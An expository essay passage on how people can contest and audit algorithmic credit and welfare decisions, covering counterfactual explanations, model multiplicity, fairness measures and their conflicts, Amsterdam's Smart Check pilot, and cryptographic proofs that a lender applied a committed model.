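A common hope is that people can combine explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give a real example from German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, and a counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. It makes no sense that asking for more money should help. (The researchers had let this tree grow without limit, and it was right about 68 per cent of applicants, when approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent.)

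If a model refuses an applicant's request but would approve a larger one, the applicant can fairly conclude that the model is wrong about something. But the mistake might be approving the larger request rather than refusing the smaller one.

One of their counterexamples, slightly adapted, shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender uses only a savings measure *x* between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment is *p*(*x*) = *x*. The lender's model is badly wrong, giving 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* otherwise. The woman's savings measure is 0.20, and her neighbour's is 0.26.

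| Applicant | True probability | Model's score | Right decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman (*x* = 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Her neighbour (*x* = 0.26) | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The woman objects that the lender approved someone almost identical to her. She is right that both should get the same decision and that the model has made a mistake. But the mistake was approving the other applicant, so a lender that corrected it would refuse them both.

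A conflict between LIME's explanation and what a person expects can reveal even less about whether a decision is wrong. In the same example, people with a savings measure of *x* = 0.60 have a true probability of 0.60 and a score of 0.80. More savings should help, but around this point the model's score falls as savings rise, and LIME would report that accurately. The scores are wrong, yet the model correctly approves everybody with a savings measure between 0.50 and 0.70.

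If two near neighbours should get the same decision but get different ones, exactly one of the decisions is wrong. This is somewhat better evidence than knowing only that there is an error somewhere, and it seems enough to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard. But it is hard to show that the two should get the same decision, because any threshold separates some people who are almost alike, such as those with true probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51.

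The argument is also less convincing for rules about sufficient reasons. Suppose anyone who has repaid three earlier loans should get another. If the woman has repaid three and the lender refused her, the refusal is wrong by definition, and she needs no anchor to prove it. Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample avoids this only because the person in it does not meet the rule's condition. In practice the lender would dispute the rule, because most such rules have exceptions. A high salary, for example, is not a sufficient reason to lend to someone with large debts.

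### Conflicting predictions

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence about the woman's own case. The first uses model multiplicity. They count models as equally good if they come from the same selection process and differ only in choices such as a setting or the random numbers that start training. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the woman while 40 approve her.

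If refusal is epistemically correct, 40 of the models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 60 are wrong. Either way, at least 40 per cent are wrong, which illustrates their theorem:

chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse.

This is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The lender's model is one of the 60, and if those 60 are right, so was the refusal, despite the disagreement. All 100 models could also refuse her wrongly because they learned from the same misleading records, and the bound would then be zero. Testing only a few models makes disagreement look rarer than it is. If models split evenly on her case and the lender trains just two, they will agree half the time, and the estimate will then be zero when it should be 50 per cent.

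A 60–40 split is a strong reason to collect more evidence about her, but it does not by itself show that she should be approved, because the same split would count equally against an approval. Whether it justifies reversal depends partly on how widely the scores vary. If they all lie close to 0.50, the lender risks little by approving her. At a score of 0.48, a lender that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default expects to lose only 4 per cent of that amount. If the scores range from 0.10 to 0.90, the models provide very little information about people like her, and the lender could be taking a much larger risk.

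Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how much the models disagreed about them. They also recommend that the lender draw the comparison models at random, without regard to the person's file, so that it can't pick only models that agree.

### Wrong data

Suppose the woman's file contains a default by someone with a similar name, and without it the model gives her a score of 0.56. A factual error like this is the clearest ground for reversing the decision. She accepts the model, the threshold and the lender's aims, and shows only that the lender applied them to the wrong facts, so the lender could resist only by casting doubt on its own model.

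However, a mistake is grounds for overturning the refusal only if correcting it would change the decision. If the corrected file scores 0.47, she has found a real error, but the refusal is still justified under the lender's standard. To check the corrected score, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, the ability to submit a limited number of altered files and see their scores.

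Counterfactuals are a poor way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank happens to tell her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she can work out that her actual ratio is already lower. If it mentions her savings instead, she learns nothing about the mistake. The bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

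### Facts that the model left out

An applicant may also have evidence about something the model does not use. In an earlier version of the loan case, three changes of address lowered the woman's score, but she had moved each time for a better job. The model's inputs include the moves but not her reasons for them. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts *overruling evidence* if taking them into account would change the decision. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, according to which people should base their beliefs on everything relevant they know.

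Suppose 100 applicants have files identical to hers, and 40 of them would repay. Thirty of the 100 moved for better jobs, and 24 of those would repay. Of the other 70, 16 would. If the lender ignores why applicants moved, it refuses all 100, including the 40 who would repay. If it considers their reasons, it approves the 30, of whom 6 would not repay, and refuses the 70, of whom 16 would. Its mistakes fall from 40 to 22.

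Freiesleben and colleagues offer a general theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are exact. It holds at a decision threshold of 0.50, but not at every threshold. For example, a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan requires a repayment probability of at least 0.80. If it approves 100 people with a probability of 0.85, 15 will default. If new evidence then divides them into 50 who will all repay and 50 of whom 35 will, the lender refuses the second 50 and makes 35 mistakes instead of 15. Its costs still fall, because 15 defaults at four units each cost 60, while 35 missed customers cost 35. The lender therefore has a reason to consider new evidence, but applicants as a whole may be no better off.

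In practice, the lender usually has no estimate of how much a new fact matters. The model learned nothing about people who move for better jobs, so the woman has to argue that the fact matters, and she and the lender end up negotiating. She will also choose which facts to submit. A lender that hears only favourable facts is not following the principle of total evidence, so it could reasonably ask her for documents or ask questions of its own.

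Sometimes no evidence exists that a decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant whose circumstances all suggest default but who would later win the lottery and repay. Refusing the loan is normatively wrong, but nobody could have known that at the time.

Explanations are more useful here than their low place among the four levels suggests. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital uses a model that predicts he is at high risk of chronic fatigue. A counterfactual shows that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is sensible because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him see that his disorder casts doubt on the prediction, though it does not prove the prediction wrong. Likewise, the woman would be unlikely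 to think of sending the lender her employment history unless she knew that her house moves had counted against her.

### Whose standards count

All of this holds the lender to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues call them "ethical", meaning only that the lender has committed itself to them. They see a practical advantage in using these standards, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender can hardly reject a standard it has adopted.

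It also means that an applicant cannot use Freiesleben and colleagues' framework to challenge the standards. Suppose the lender raised its threshold to 0.90 out of excessive caution and refused a woman whose true probability of repaying was 0.85. The refusal would be epistemically correct. A refusal based on accurate probabilities would also be epistemically correct even if those probabilities reflected past discrimination, for instance because members of one group have had worse jobs and so default more often. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can object to such decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those objections to others.

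If a job applicant can show that the employer's model would have offered him an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote think this can be enough to demand reversal, even if the model is accurate. A counterfactual is much stronger evidence here than in the neighbour example, because the complaint is about what the decision depended on, not whether the prediction was right. It should not matter whether a smaller change would also have produced an interview, or whether race was the main reason.

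The counterfactual is often only part of the case for overturning a decision. Kyle Behm, the applicant who failed employers' personality tests, would have needed to show that a better test score would have got him an interview, that his bipolar disorder had lowered the score, and that the disorder was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant given the same counterfactual might not.

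The right counterfactual can also be hard to find. An applicant might have got an interview if they had been a white man, but not if only their race or only their gender had been different. Even if each characteristic has only one alternative, there are three possible changes to check with two characteristics and 31 with five. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose their own queries instead of relying on the employer's selection. The number of queries would have to be limited, because people could otherwise use them to copy the model or extract personal data from it. Huang and Grote also recommend case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, much like the advocates in Vredenburgh's proposal, because applicants may not realise which facts about themselves are relevant.

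### Challenging a model that nobody understands

Someone could see an error in the file, a disagreement among 100 models or a missing fact about house moves without following the model's calculation. A person can therefore show that a decision was unjust or mistaken without knowing exactly how it came about. This supports the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) that where people cannot understand how a system works, the ability to challenge its outputs may be an acceptable substitute.

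Walmsley distinguishes *outward* transparency, such as honesty about a system's purpose and limits, from *functional* transparency about how the system works. Companies can achieve outward transparency simply by being honest. Functional transparency is often unachievable, and he suggests three ways contestability can take its place.

It can help to have a person review the model's output and treat it as a single piece of evidence. This is slower, and reviewers bring biases of their own. Experiments involving apartments also suggest that reviewers who see the model's answer may fail to notice what is unusual about a case.

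Another option is to ask users during development whether the system seems accurate and fair. Walmsley acknowledges that this produces systems that people *perceive* as fair. Those perceptions depend so much on a polite explanation and a favourable result that this is a weak safeguard unless developers also check the decisions.

His most ambitious idea is to retrain the model on successful challenges, much as a music service learns from the songs its listeners reject. He acknowledges that a listener and a music service want roughly the same thing, whereas nearly every defendant would like a lower risk score. He suggests using other signals, such as how often a parole board overrides the model, or whether borrowers repay despite a prediction that they would not. Lenders can get the second signal only if they make some of those loans. Challenges also come disproportionately from people with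 the time and confidence to make them, so a model trained on them might improve most for those who need it least. And if explanations discourage people from appealing, as in the Dublin study, there will be fewer challenges to learn from.

Walmsley also notes that bias is easier to detect in a whole system than in one decision. Statistics can show that a lender treats one group worse, but the lender can usually find a plausible defence of a single refusal. Under his proposal, individuals therefore have to do the most in the cases that are hardest to prove.

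### Who gathers the evidence?

A refused loan applicant knows her own life better than anyone. But if she has to find the error in the decision herself, she starts with almost none of what she needs, because the lender holds the file, the model and the records needed to train alternative models.

The lender can show all refused applicants the facts it used, at little cost, so that they can correct any errors. It can also train its 100 comparison models once and run each new file through all of them. These expenses hardly grow with the number of applicants. Reading letters about house moves and paying case workers cost more with every challenge, so it makes sense to concentrate that effort on cases where the models disagree or their predictions are least reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues also think that evidence that could overrule a prediction matters most in those cases.

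Lenders have some legitimate objections. Applicants who can query a model may learn to manipulate it, and Huang and Grote warn that people who are already well off are better placed to do this. Access can also expose trade secrets, and every comparison model has to meet the same requirements as the one in use. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions means little without the evidence these queries and comparisons provide, and that a lender who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable, but they point out that the alternatives have drawbacks too. If independent experts test the model and nobody has to answer individual applicants, those applicants no longer have any part in correcting decisions about themselves.

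Someone also has to judge the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender and the applicant want the same thing, since a lender gains from finding borrowers who will repay, and they leave open who should mediate when interests conflict. But even a lender that wants good customers has reason not to look too closely, because if the woman proves that a stranger's default was in her file, it may have to recheck thousands of other files. The lender should therefore not be the only judge of whether her proof is good enough.

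## Can unfair treatment be found and corrected without understanding the model?

Anyone who has a lender's decisions can check whether it refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men by comparing many of those decisions, without knowing how the model reached them. If such *outcome testing* is reliable, a lender could show that it treats groups fairly even if nobody can understand its model.

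### Counting decisions and errors

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Error rates also depend on what happens afterwards. For a lender, they are how often it refuses people who would repay and how often it approves people who would default.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 of A and 50 of B would repay. The lender compares its current model with an alternative:

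| | Current model, A | Current model, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 42 | 58 | 50 |
| Approved and would repay | 50 | 36 | 49 | 40 |
| Approved but would default | 10 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Refused but would repay | 10 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The current model's selection rates are 60 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B, a ratio of 0.70. The alternative's are 58 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.86. Both models are right about 160 of the 200 people. They are also equally profitable if the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, because the current model's loans produce 86 repayments and 16 defaults, and the alternative's produce 89 and 19, a difference of 70 in each case. But the current model refuses 28 per cent of the people in B who would repay, compared with 20 per cent for the alternative.

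Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, though some testers prefer a threshold of 0.90. The alternative passes at 0.80 but fails at 0.90. So would a model that made no mistakes, because it would approve 60 of A and 50 of B, a ratio of 0.83. A low ratio is therefore a reason to look for a better model, but not proof that the lender has treated anyone unfairly.

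### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Whether a business has violated American discrimination law can depend on whether it had a *less discriminatory alternative*, an option that would have met its needs equally well with less disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that one almost always exists when a model produces a disparity, because equally accurate models can make their mistakes about different people, a property called model multiplicity.

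Engineers already try out different inputs, settings and ways of filling in missing data when they build a model. If they compare the resulting models only by accuracy, they would find the fairer one only by luck, so Black and colleagues want them to measure disparity as well. Changing what a model predicts can also help. Researchers working with American tax records reduced disparities without new data by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had cheated.

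Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a very simple search. They retrained each type of model 10,000 times on random samples of the same records, drew up to 100 of the resulting models, and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. They then measured the gap again on separate data. For predicting who earned over $50,000 a year, the gap fell by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1 point for ensembles of trees. The ensembles also became slightly more useful by the researchers' measure, but logistic regression became less useful. On a small set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no reliable difference.

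They also worked out when equal selection rates must reduce accuracy. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 60 of A and 50 of B. Making the rates equal would take ten mistakes, such as refusing ten good applicants from A, and would leave the model right about 190 of 200 people. Equal rates are compatible with any accuracy up to 95 per cent, so a lender whose model is 80 per cent accurate cannot claim that this accuracy requires unequal rates. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows who will repay, so it does not provide a model that the lender could use. Finding the least discriminatory model is also NP-hard, although Laufer and colleagues prove that someone with full information about the population could get very close to it efficiently.

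Upstart, an American lending platform that uses machine learning and data about borrowers' education, let outsiders try such a search. It agreed with two advocacy groups to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reported that Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor tried different inputs and settings and found an alternative model that had a smaller disparity and would probably have been viable. Upstart had changed its model by then.

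The two sides never agreed on what "equally accurate" means. The monitor reasoned that nobody knows exactly how well a model will perform, so an alternative is good enough if its performance falls within the current model's likely range. Upstart objected that this would unacceptably compromise accuracy and proposed its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. Relman Colfax's final report of the same title (2024) warned that if an alternative must exactly match the current model's measured performance, lenders may rarely or never adopt fairer models. That seems right, but under the monitor's rule, a lender that accepted a small loss of accuracy at every update and compared each new model only with the last could lose a good deal of accuracy over several years.

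### Is a model easier to catch than a person?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. One reason is that people can rerun a model with one fact changed, which they cannot do with a loan officer.

They also point out that, before any model exists, people choose its target, the facts it may use and the past cases it learns from. An investigator can change one of these choices, train the model again and see how much of a disparity disappears. If leaving out one fact cuts the gap between A and B from 18 percentage points to 12, that fact accounts for 6 points in that model. The investigator learns which choice to question, even if nobody can follow the model's calculation.

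According to NCLC's *Examples of Discrimination* (2025), the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with Massachusetts over a model that the state considered discriminatory. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. A rule also automatically refused people based on their immigration status. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the state was right.

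The argument depends on the lender keeping the training data, the target, the list of facts it considered and every version of the model it has used. Without these records, an investigator may be little better off than with a loan officer who has forgotten the case. Kleinberg and his co-authors were therefore optimistic only if rules required such records. Upstart's change of model shows how quickly a model under investigation can go out of use.

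### Why measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, people must decide which rates should be equal. Popoola and Sheppard list three common requirements: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in every group. When groups differ in how often their members repay, a model generally cannot meet all three.

The conflict between error rates and the meaning of an approval follows from a short equation. Within each group,

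odds that an approved applicant repays = odds that any applicant repays × (share of repayers approved ÷ share of defaulters approved).

In group A, 60 people would repay and 40 would not, so the odds are 1.5. In group B, the odds are 1. Suppose the lender makes its error rates equal by approving 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters in both groups. The last term is then 80/20, or 4, for both, and the odds for approved applicants are 6 in A and 4 in B. About 86 per cent of the approved members of A will repay, compared with 80 per cent in B. The lender can make those figures equal only by making its error rates unequal, unless the groups have the same repayment rate or it approves no defaulters.

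The lender's two models illustrate the conflict. Switching to the alternative narrows the gap in wrongful refusals from 11 percentage points to 2, but widens the gap in repayment among approved applicants from 3 points to 4. Under the current model, 83 per cent of approved applicants from A and 86 per cent from B would repay, compared with 84 and 80 per cent under the alternative.

The equation does not depend on how the decisions are made, so it applies equally to a neural network, a three-line scorecard and a loan officer. A readable model would therefore not remove the conflict. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter most, and can defend that choice in ordinary language.

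### Amsterdam's welfare model

From 2019 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications that deserved investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It deliberately chose a type of model that people can read, an explainable boosting machine, and gave it 15 inputs, leaving out gender, nationality and age.

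Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the code and had the city run tests on its data. For the original model, the results were:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
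| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that, by the city's own labels, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants. Because these rates differed, some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

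The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as people with Western ones.

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. This made the model less likely to associate facts common among migrants with faulty applications. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice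 on almost every sensitive characteristic.

The correction substantially widened other gaps, both in the share of flags that were wrong and between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates the case in calling such a trade-off mathematically inevitable. The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model that made fewer mistakes about everyone could narrow several gaps together.

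Then the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigating. The city ended the pilot that November, having spent about €500,000 and a further €35,000 on consultants.

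The model probably failed in part because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though anyone could inspect how the model used all 15 inputs. Being able to inspect the model did not prevent the problem, and a count of outcomes exposed it. But an earlier count had suggested that the model was fair, so a lender or a city has to keep testing a model after starting to use it.

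The city also tested its caseworkers, as a comparison for the model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Such evidence about people is rare, and it supports Kleinberg and his co-authors, since the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model. After cancelling the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Some objections were not about bias, so comparing groups could not have answered them. A council of welfare recipients and advocates opposed the whole experiment as disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

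### What outcome tests miss

A lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot directly compare how it treats each race. It can guess race from other data, as Upstart's monitor did, but the monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable. Guessing also tends to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B, and the groups are the same size. If it guesses correctly for 80 per cent of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to whom it approves, the approval rate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42 = 56.4 per cent for people labelled A and 45.6 per cent for those labelled B. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, just enough to pass the 0.80 test, although the decisions are the same.

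Data on outcomes are often missing too. As Laufer and colleagues note, a lender can measure selection rates as soon as it uses a model, but it may wait years to see who repays, and it learns this only for the people it approved. It therefore has to estimate its error rates from older data or guess them.

Unfair treatment is also harder to detect in small groups. If 42 of 100 people in group B get loans, compared with 60 of 100 in group A, chance is an unlikely explanation. If B has only 20 applicants, the same 18-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, too little to rule out chance. Combining race, sex and age can easily produce 40 such subgroups, and testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would give about two false alarms even if the model treated them all alike. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes tests that adapt to the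 size of the group and identify where there are too few data to detect unfairness. This prevents unjustified accusations, but it gives the smallest minorities no assurance that a model is fair to them.

Testers also need access to data. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had to trust the totals that the city sent back. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate how it had split its data for training and testing. Someone suing a company usually gets less help. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show that a fairer model exists without training one as large as the defendant's. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, measures how accuracy trades off against disparity in each, and uses a formula to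 estimate the trade-off for a model of the defendant's size. The defendant would still have to supply a small sample of its training data and disclose the size of its model and dataset. Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data.

A company can also game the tests. If it trains 100 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement is independently off by about 3 points, the best-looking model will typically show a gap of about 2.5 points. The company can present that model to the auditor, though testing it on fresh data would expose the trick. Claimants can cheat in a similar way, by using what happened after the model's release to pick an alternative that nobody could have recognised as fairer beforehand. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid and then every new applicant. It has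 perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. They conclude that a court must also ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

A model can treat groups unequally even when their totals are equal. Ferrara points out that it might favour a group on one fact and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out. He proposes training a second model to guess people's group from the SHAP shares in their explanations. If it succeeds, the decisions depend on group membership in some way, but perhaps only because one group has higher incomes, and SHAP shares can themselves mislead. Upstart's monitor found no evidence that any single input stood in for race, but its method could not show whether the model was internally combining inputs into a substitute for race. Without an understanding of the model, that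 question about discrimination stayed open.

Comparisons between groups miss some unfairness. A model that refuses Jamila because of her name could approve a similar member of her group in her place, and every group's rates would stay the same. *Individual fairness* is meant to cover such cases. Popoola and Sheppard's version requires the difference between two people's results to be no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the people themselves. Someone must first decide which differences between people count, which is the point in dispute in Jamila's case.

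Correcting a disparity can give someone a new reason to complain. When the lender switches to its alternative model, the number of creditworthy people it approves in group A falls from 50 to 49, so at least one person who would have repaid loses a loan that the current model would have given her. The lender's improved figures don't explain why she should be the one to lose out.

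## Can an organisation answer for a model that nobody fully understands?

A lender that cannot explain how its model arrived at 0.40 can still say who chose the model, how they tested it and why they thought it good enough to use. Some scholars think these answers are enough for accountability. Others think learned models give everyone involved an excuse, so that in practice nobody answers for a wrong refusal.

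### The judgment that a model is fit for use

*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that people who call a computer system a black box overlook the human decisions behind it. People build software for a purpose, and before they use it, somebody concludes that it is fit for that purpose. Others can examine that person's reasons, whether good or bad, even if they cannot follow how the software works. Kroll would ask the lender who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the model meets the requirements in practice. He would also have people measure the model's inputs, its outputs and their effects on borrowers.

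He points to engineers who build aircraft and power plants. They begin with *invariants*, properties that must always hold. For example, a plane's control surfaces must respond whenever the pilot moves the controls. For critical software, they also write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. A lender's invariant might be that repaying an earlier loan never lowers an applicant's score. If the model is small enough, a computer can check this for every possible applicant.

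Kroll concedes that learning methods are generally hard to understand mechanically, and that developers too often apply them to data without considering what the results should capture. But he calls this a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and says that using inadequate technology is malpractice. That is a good answer to a lender that pleads complexity, because the lender was wrong to use its model unless it had tested it properly, in which case it can cite those tests to justify using it.

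His concession is a bigger problem when someone has to judge whether the grounds are good. Kroll says that reviewers should reject a credit model based on borrowers' clothing, even if clothes predict repayment, because wearing nice clothes does not make anyone creditworthy. That is easy if clothing is a listed input, but a model can also combine permitted facts into a substitute for a forbidden one. Upstart's monitor could not tell whether the lender's model did this with race. Judging whether a model is fit for use can therefore require some of the mechanical knowledge that Kroll admits is hard to get.

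### Proving which rule the lender used

Design records describe the model that the lender says it uses. They do not establish that it used that model on the woman, since it could have raised the threshold after seeing her file. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and six co-authors proposed that decision-makers use cryptography to prove that they applied one fixed rule to everybody, without publishing the rule. For the loan, it would work roughly like this:

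1. Before taking applications, the lender picks a long random number *r* and publishes *C* = *H*(model, threshold, *r*). *H* is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string.
2. Nobody can work out the model from *C*, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different model that gives the same *C*. It has committed itself to a rule that it keeps secret.
3. The lender refuses the woman and sends her a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a block of data proving that the model and threshold behind *C* lead to a refusal for her file, while revealing nothing else about them.
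4. She, or someone acting for her, runs a public program that accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If a court later wants to examine the rule, the lender hands over the model, the threshold and *r*. The court recomputes *C* to confirm that this is the rule the lender committed to.

Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Many systems require the lender to express its calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so comparing a false calculation with the true one at a point drawn at random from *N* misses the difference with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. Designers make *N* enormous to keep this probability small.

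The method also works for random draws if the organiser commits to the list of names before a public source supplies the random number. In Lazar's example, a secret draw selected a constable to police litter. With this method, he could have proved that he had the job.

### How large a model can a proof cover?

Early systems of this kind handled only small neural networks, but recent ones cover language models, which read and write text as tokens (words or parts of words). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a timing for an older system, zkLLM. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a newer system and compares it with FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

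| System | Model | Adjustable numbers | Proving time | Keeps the model secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The hardware and text lengths differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. But Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so a lender with 10,000 applicants a month would pay about $640. The lender's difficulty with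 Sable would be secrecy, because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model, and the lender would produce that many in two months.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most likely next token. That is a severe limit for a chatbot, but it could be enough for a lender whose model answers yes or no. All of these systems can handle models far larger than a small network that scores 20 facts, so size is unlikely to be the obstacle for a lender with such a model.

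All three systems prove calculations done in exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally run language models with rounded decimals. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the proof therefore covers a stand-in rather than the model customers use. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A lender could avoid this problem by making the whole-number version its official rule and deciding every case with it.

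Song would leave the original model unchanged and check randomly chosen pieces of its calculation. If a share σ of the pieces is wrong, *k* independent checks all miss the fault with probability (1 − σ)^*k*. A set of 105 checks will almost certainly catch tampering with half the pieces, but will miss tampering with 1 per cent of them about 35 per cent of the time. This suits a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted a cheaper model. It is less suitable for an applicant who suspects that somebody altered her result, and Song says that the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

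Researchers have also begun working on ways to prove how a company trained its model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but these are estimates made by adding up the timings of separate operations.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the lender commits to a model that marks down anyone named Jamila. Every Jamila will receive a valid proof that the lender applied the same rule to her as to everyone else. The proof rules out a decision made on a whim or a rule changed for one person, but it gives no reason for the rule. It would also be valid if her file wrongly included a stranger's loan default, because it covers only what the model did with the file.

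A lender could also prove, for instance, that its committed model gives the woman the same score when it reads her file with her sex changed. But someone has to choose that test and decide that passing it matters. Similarly, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, dislike the phrase "accountable algorithms" because they think it shifts responsibility from people to technology and turns a moral duty that people owe one another into a procedural property of software.

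### Writing down why the model is as it is

Selbst and Barocas propose requiring developers to document their choices, so that others can judge a model even when its patterns make no intuitive sense. The record should cover the project's aims and constraints, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its output. A lender that wants to maximise profit may predict the expected profit from each applicant, while one that wants to avoid losses may predict default. Two lenders could also use the same model but treat an applicant with a 60 per cent chance of default differently. One may automatically refuse everyone above 50 per cent, while a credit union with a community mission may have a loan officer review everyone from 40 to 60 per cent.

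In their main example, a lender scores loan applicants using data from social media. The data predict default reliably, but nobody can say why, and Black applicants who were refused sue for discrimination. If the law demanded an intuitive link between each fact and repayment, the lender's engineer could say only that the data showed a correlation, and the lender would lose. With proper records, the engineer might show that the team had built the model with and without the social media data, and that including them reduced the racial disparity. In that case, a rule against using unexplained patterns would have kept the larger disparity.

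Selbst and Barocas do not think such a record settles the case. The engineer might instead show that more intuitive facts would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect, and a court would have to decide how far the expense excuses not using them. They expect that some models will be hard to judge even with full documentation. Some of the worst practices, though, can be recognised as wrong without examining the model. For example, a lender could use an ordinary prediction of default to find reliable borrowers in neglected neighbourhoods and charge them extra because they have nowhere else to go.

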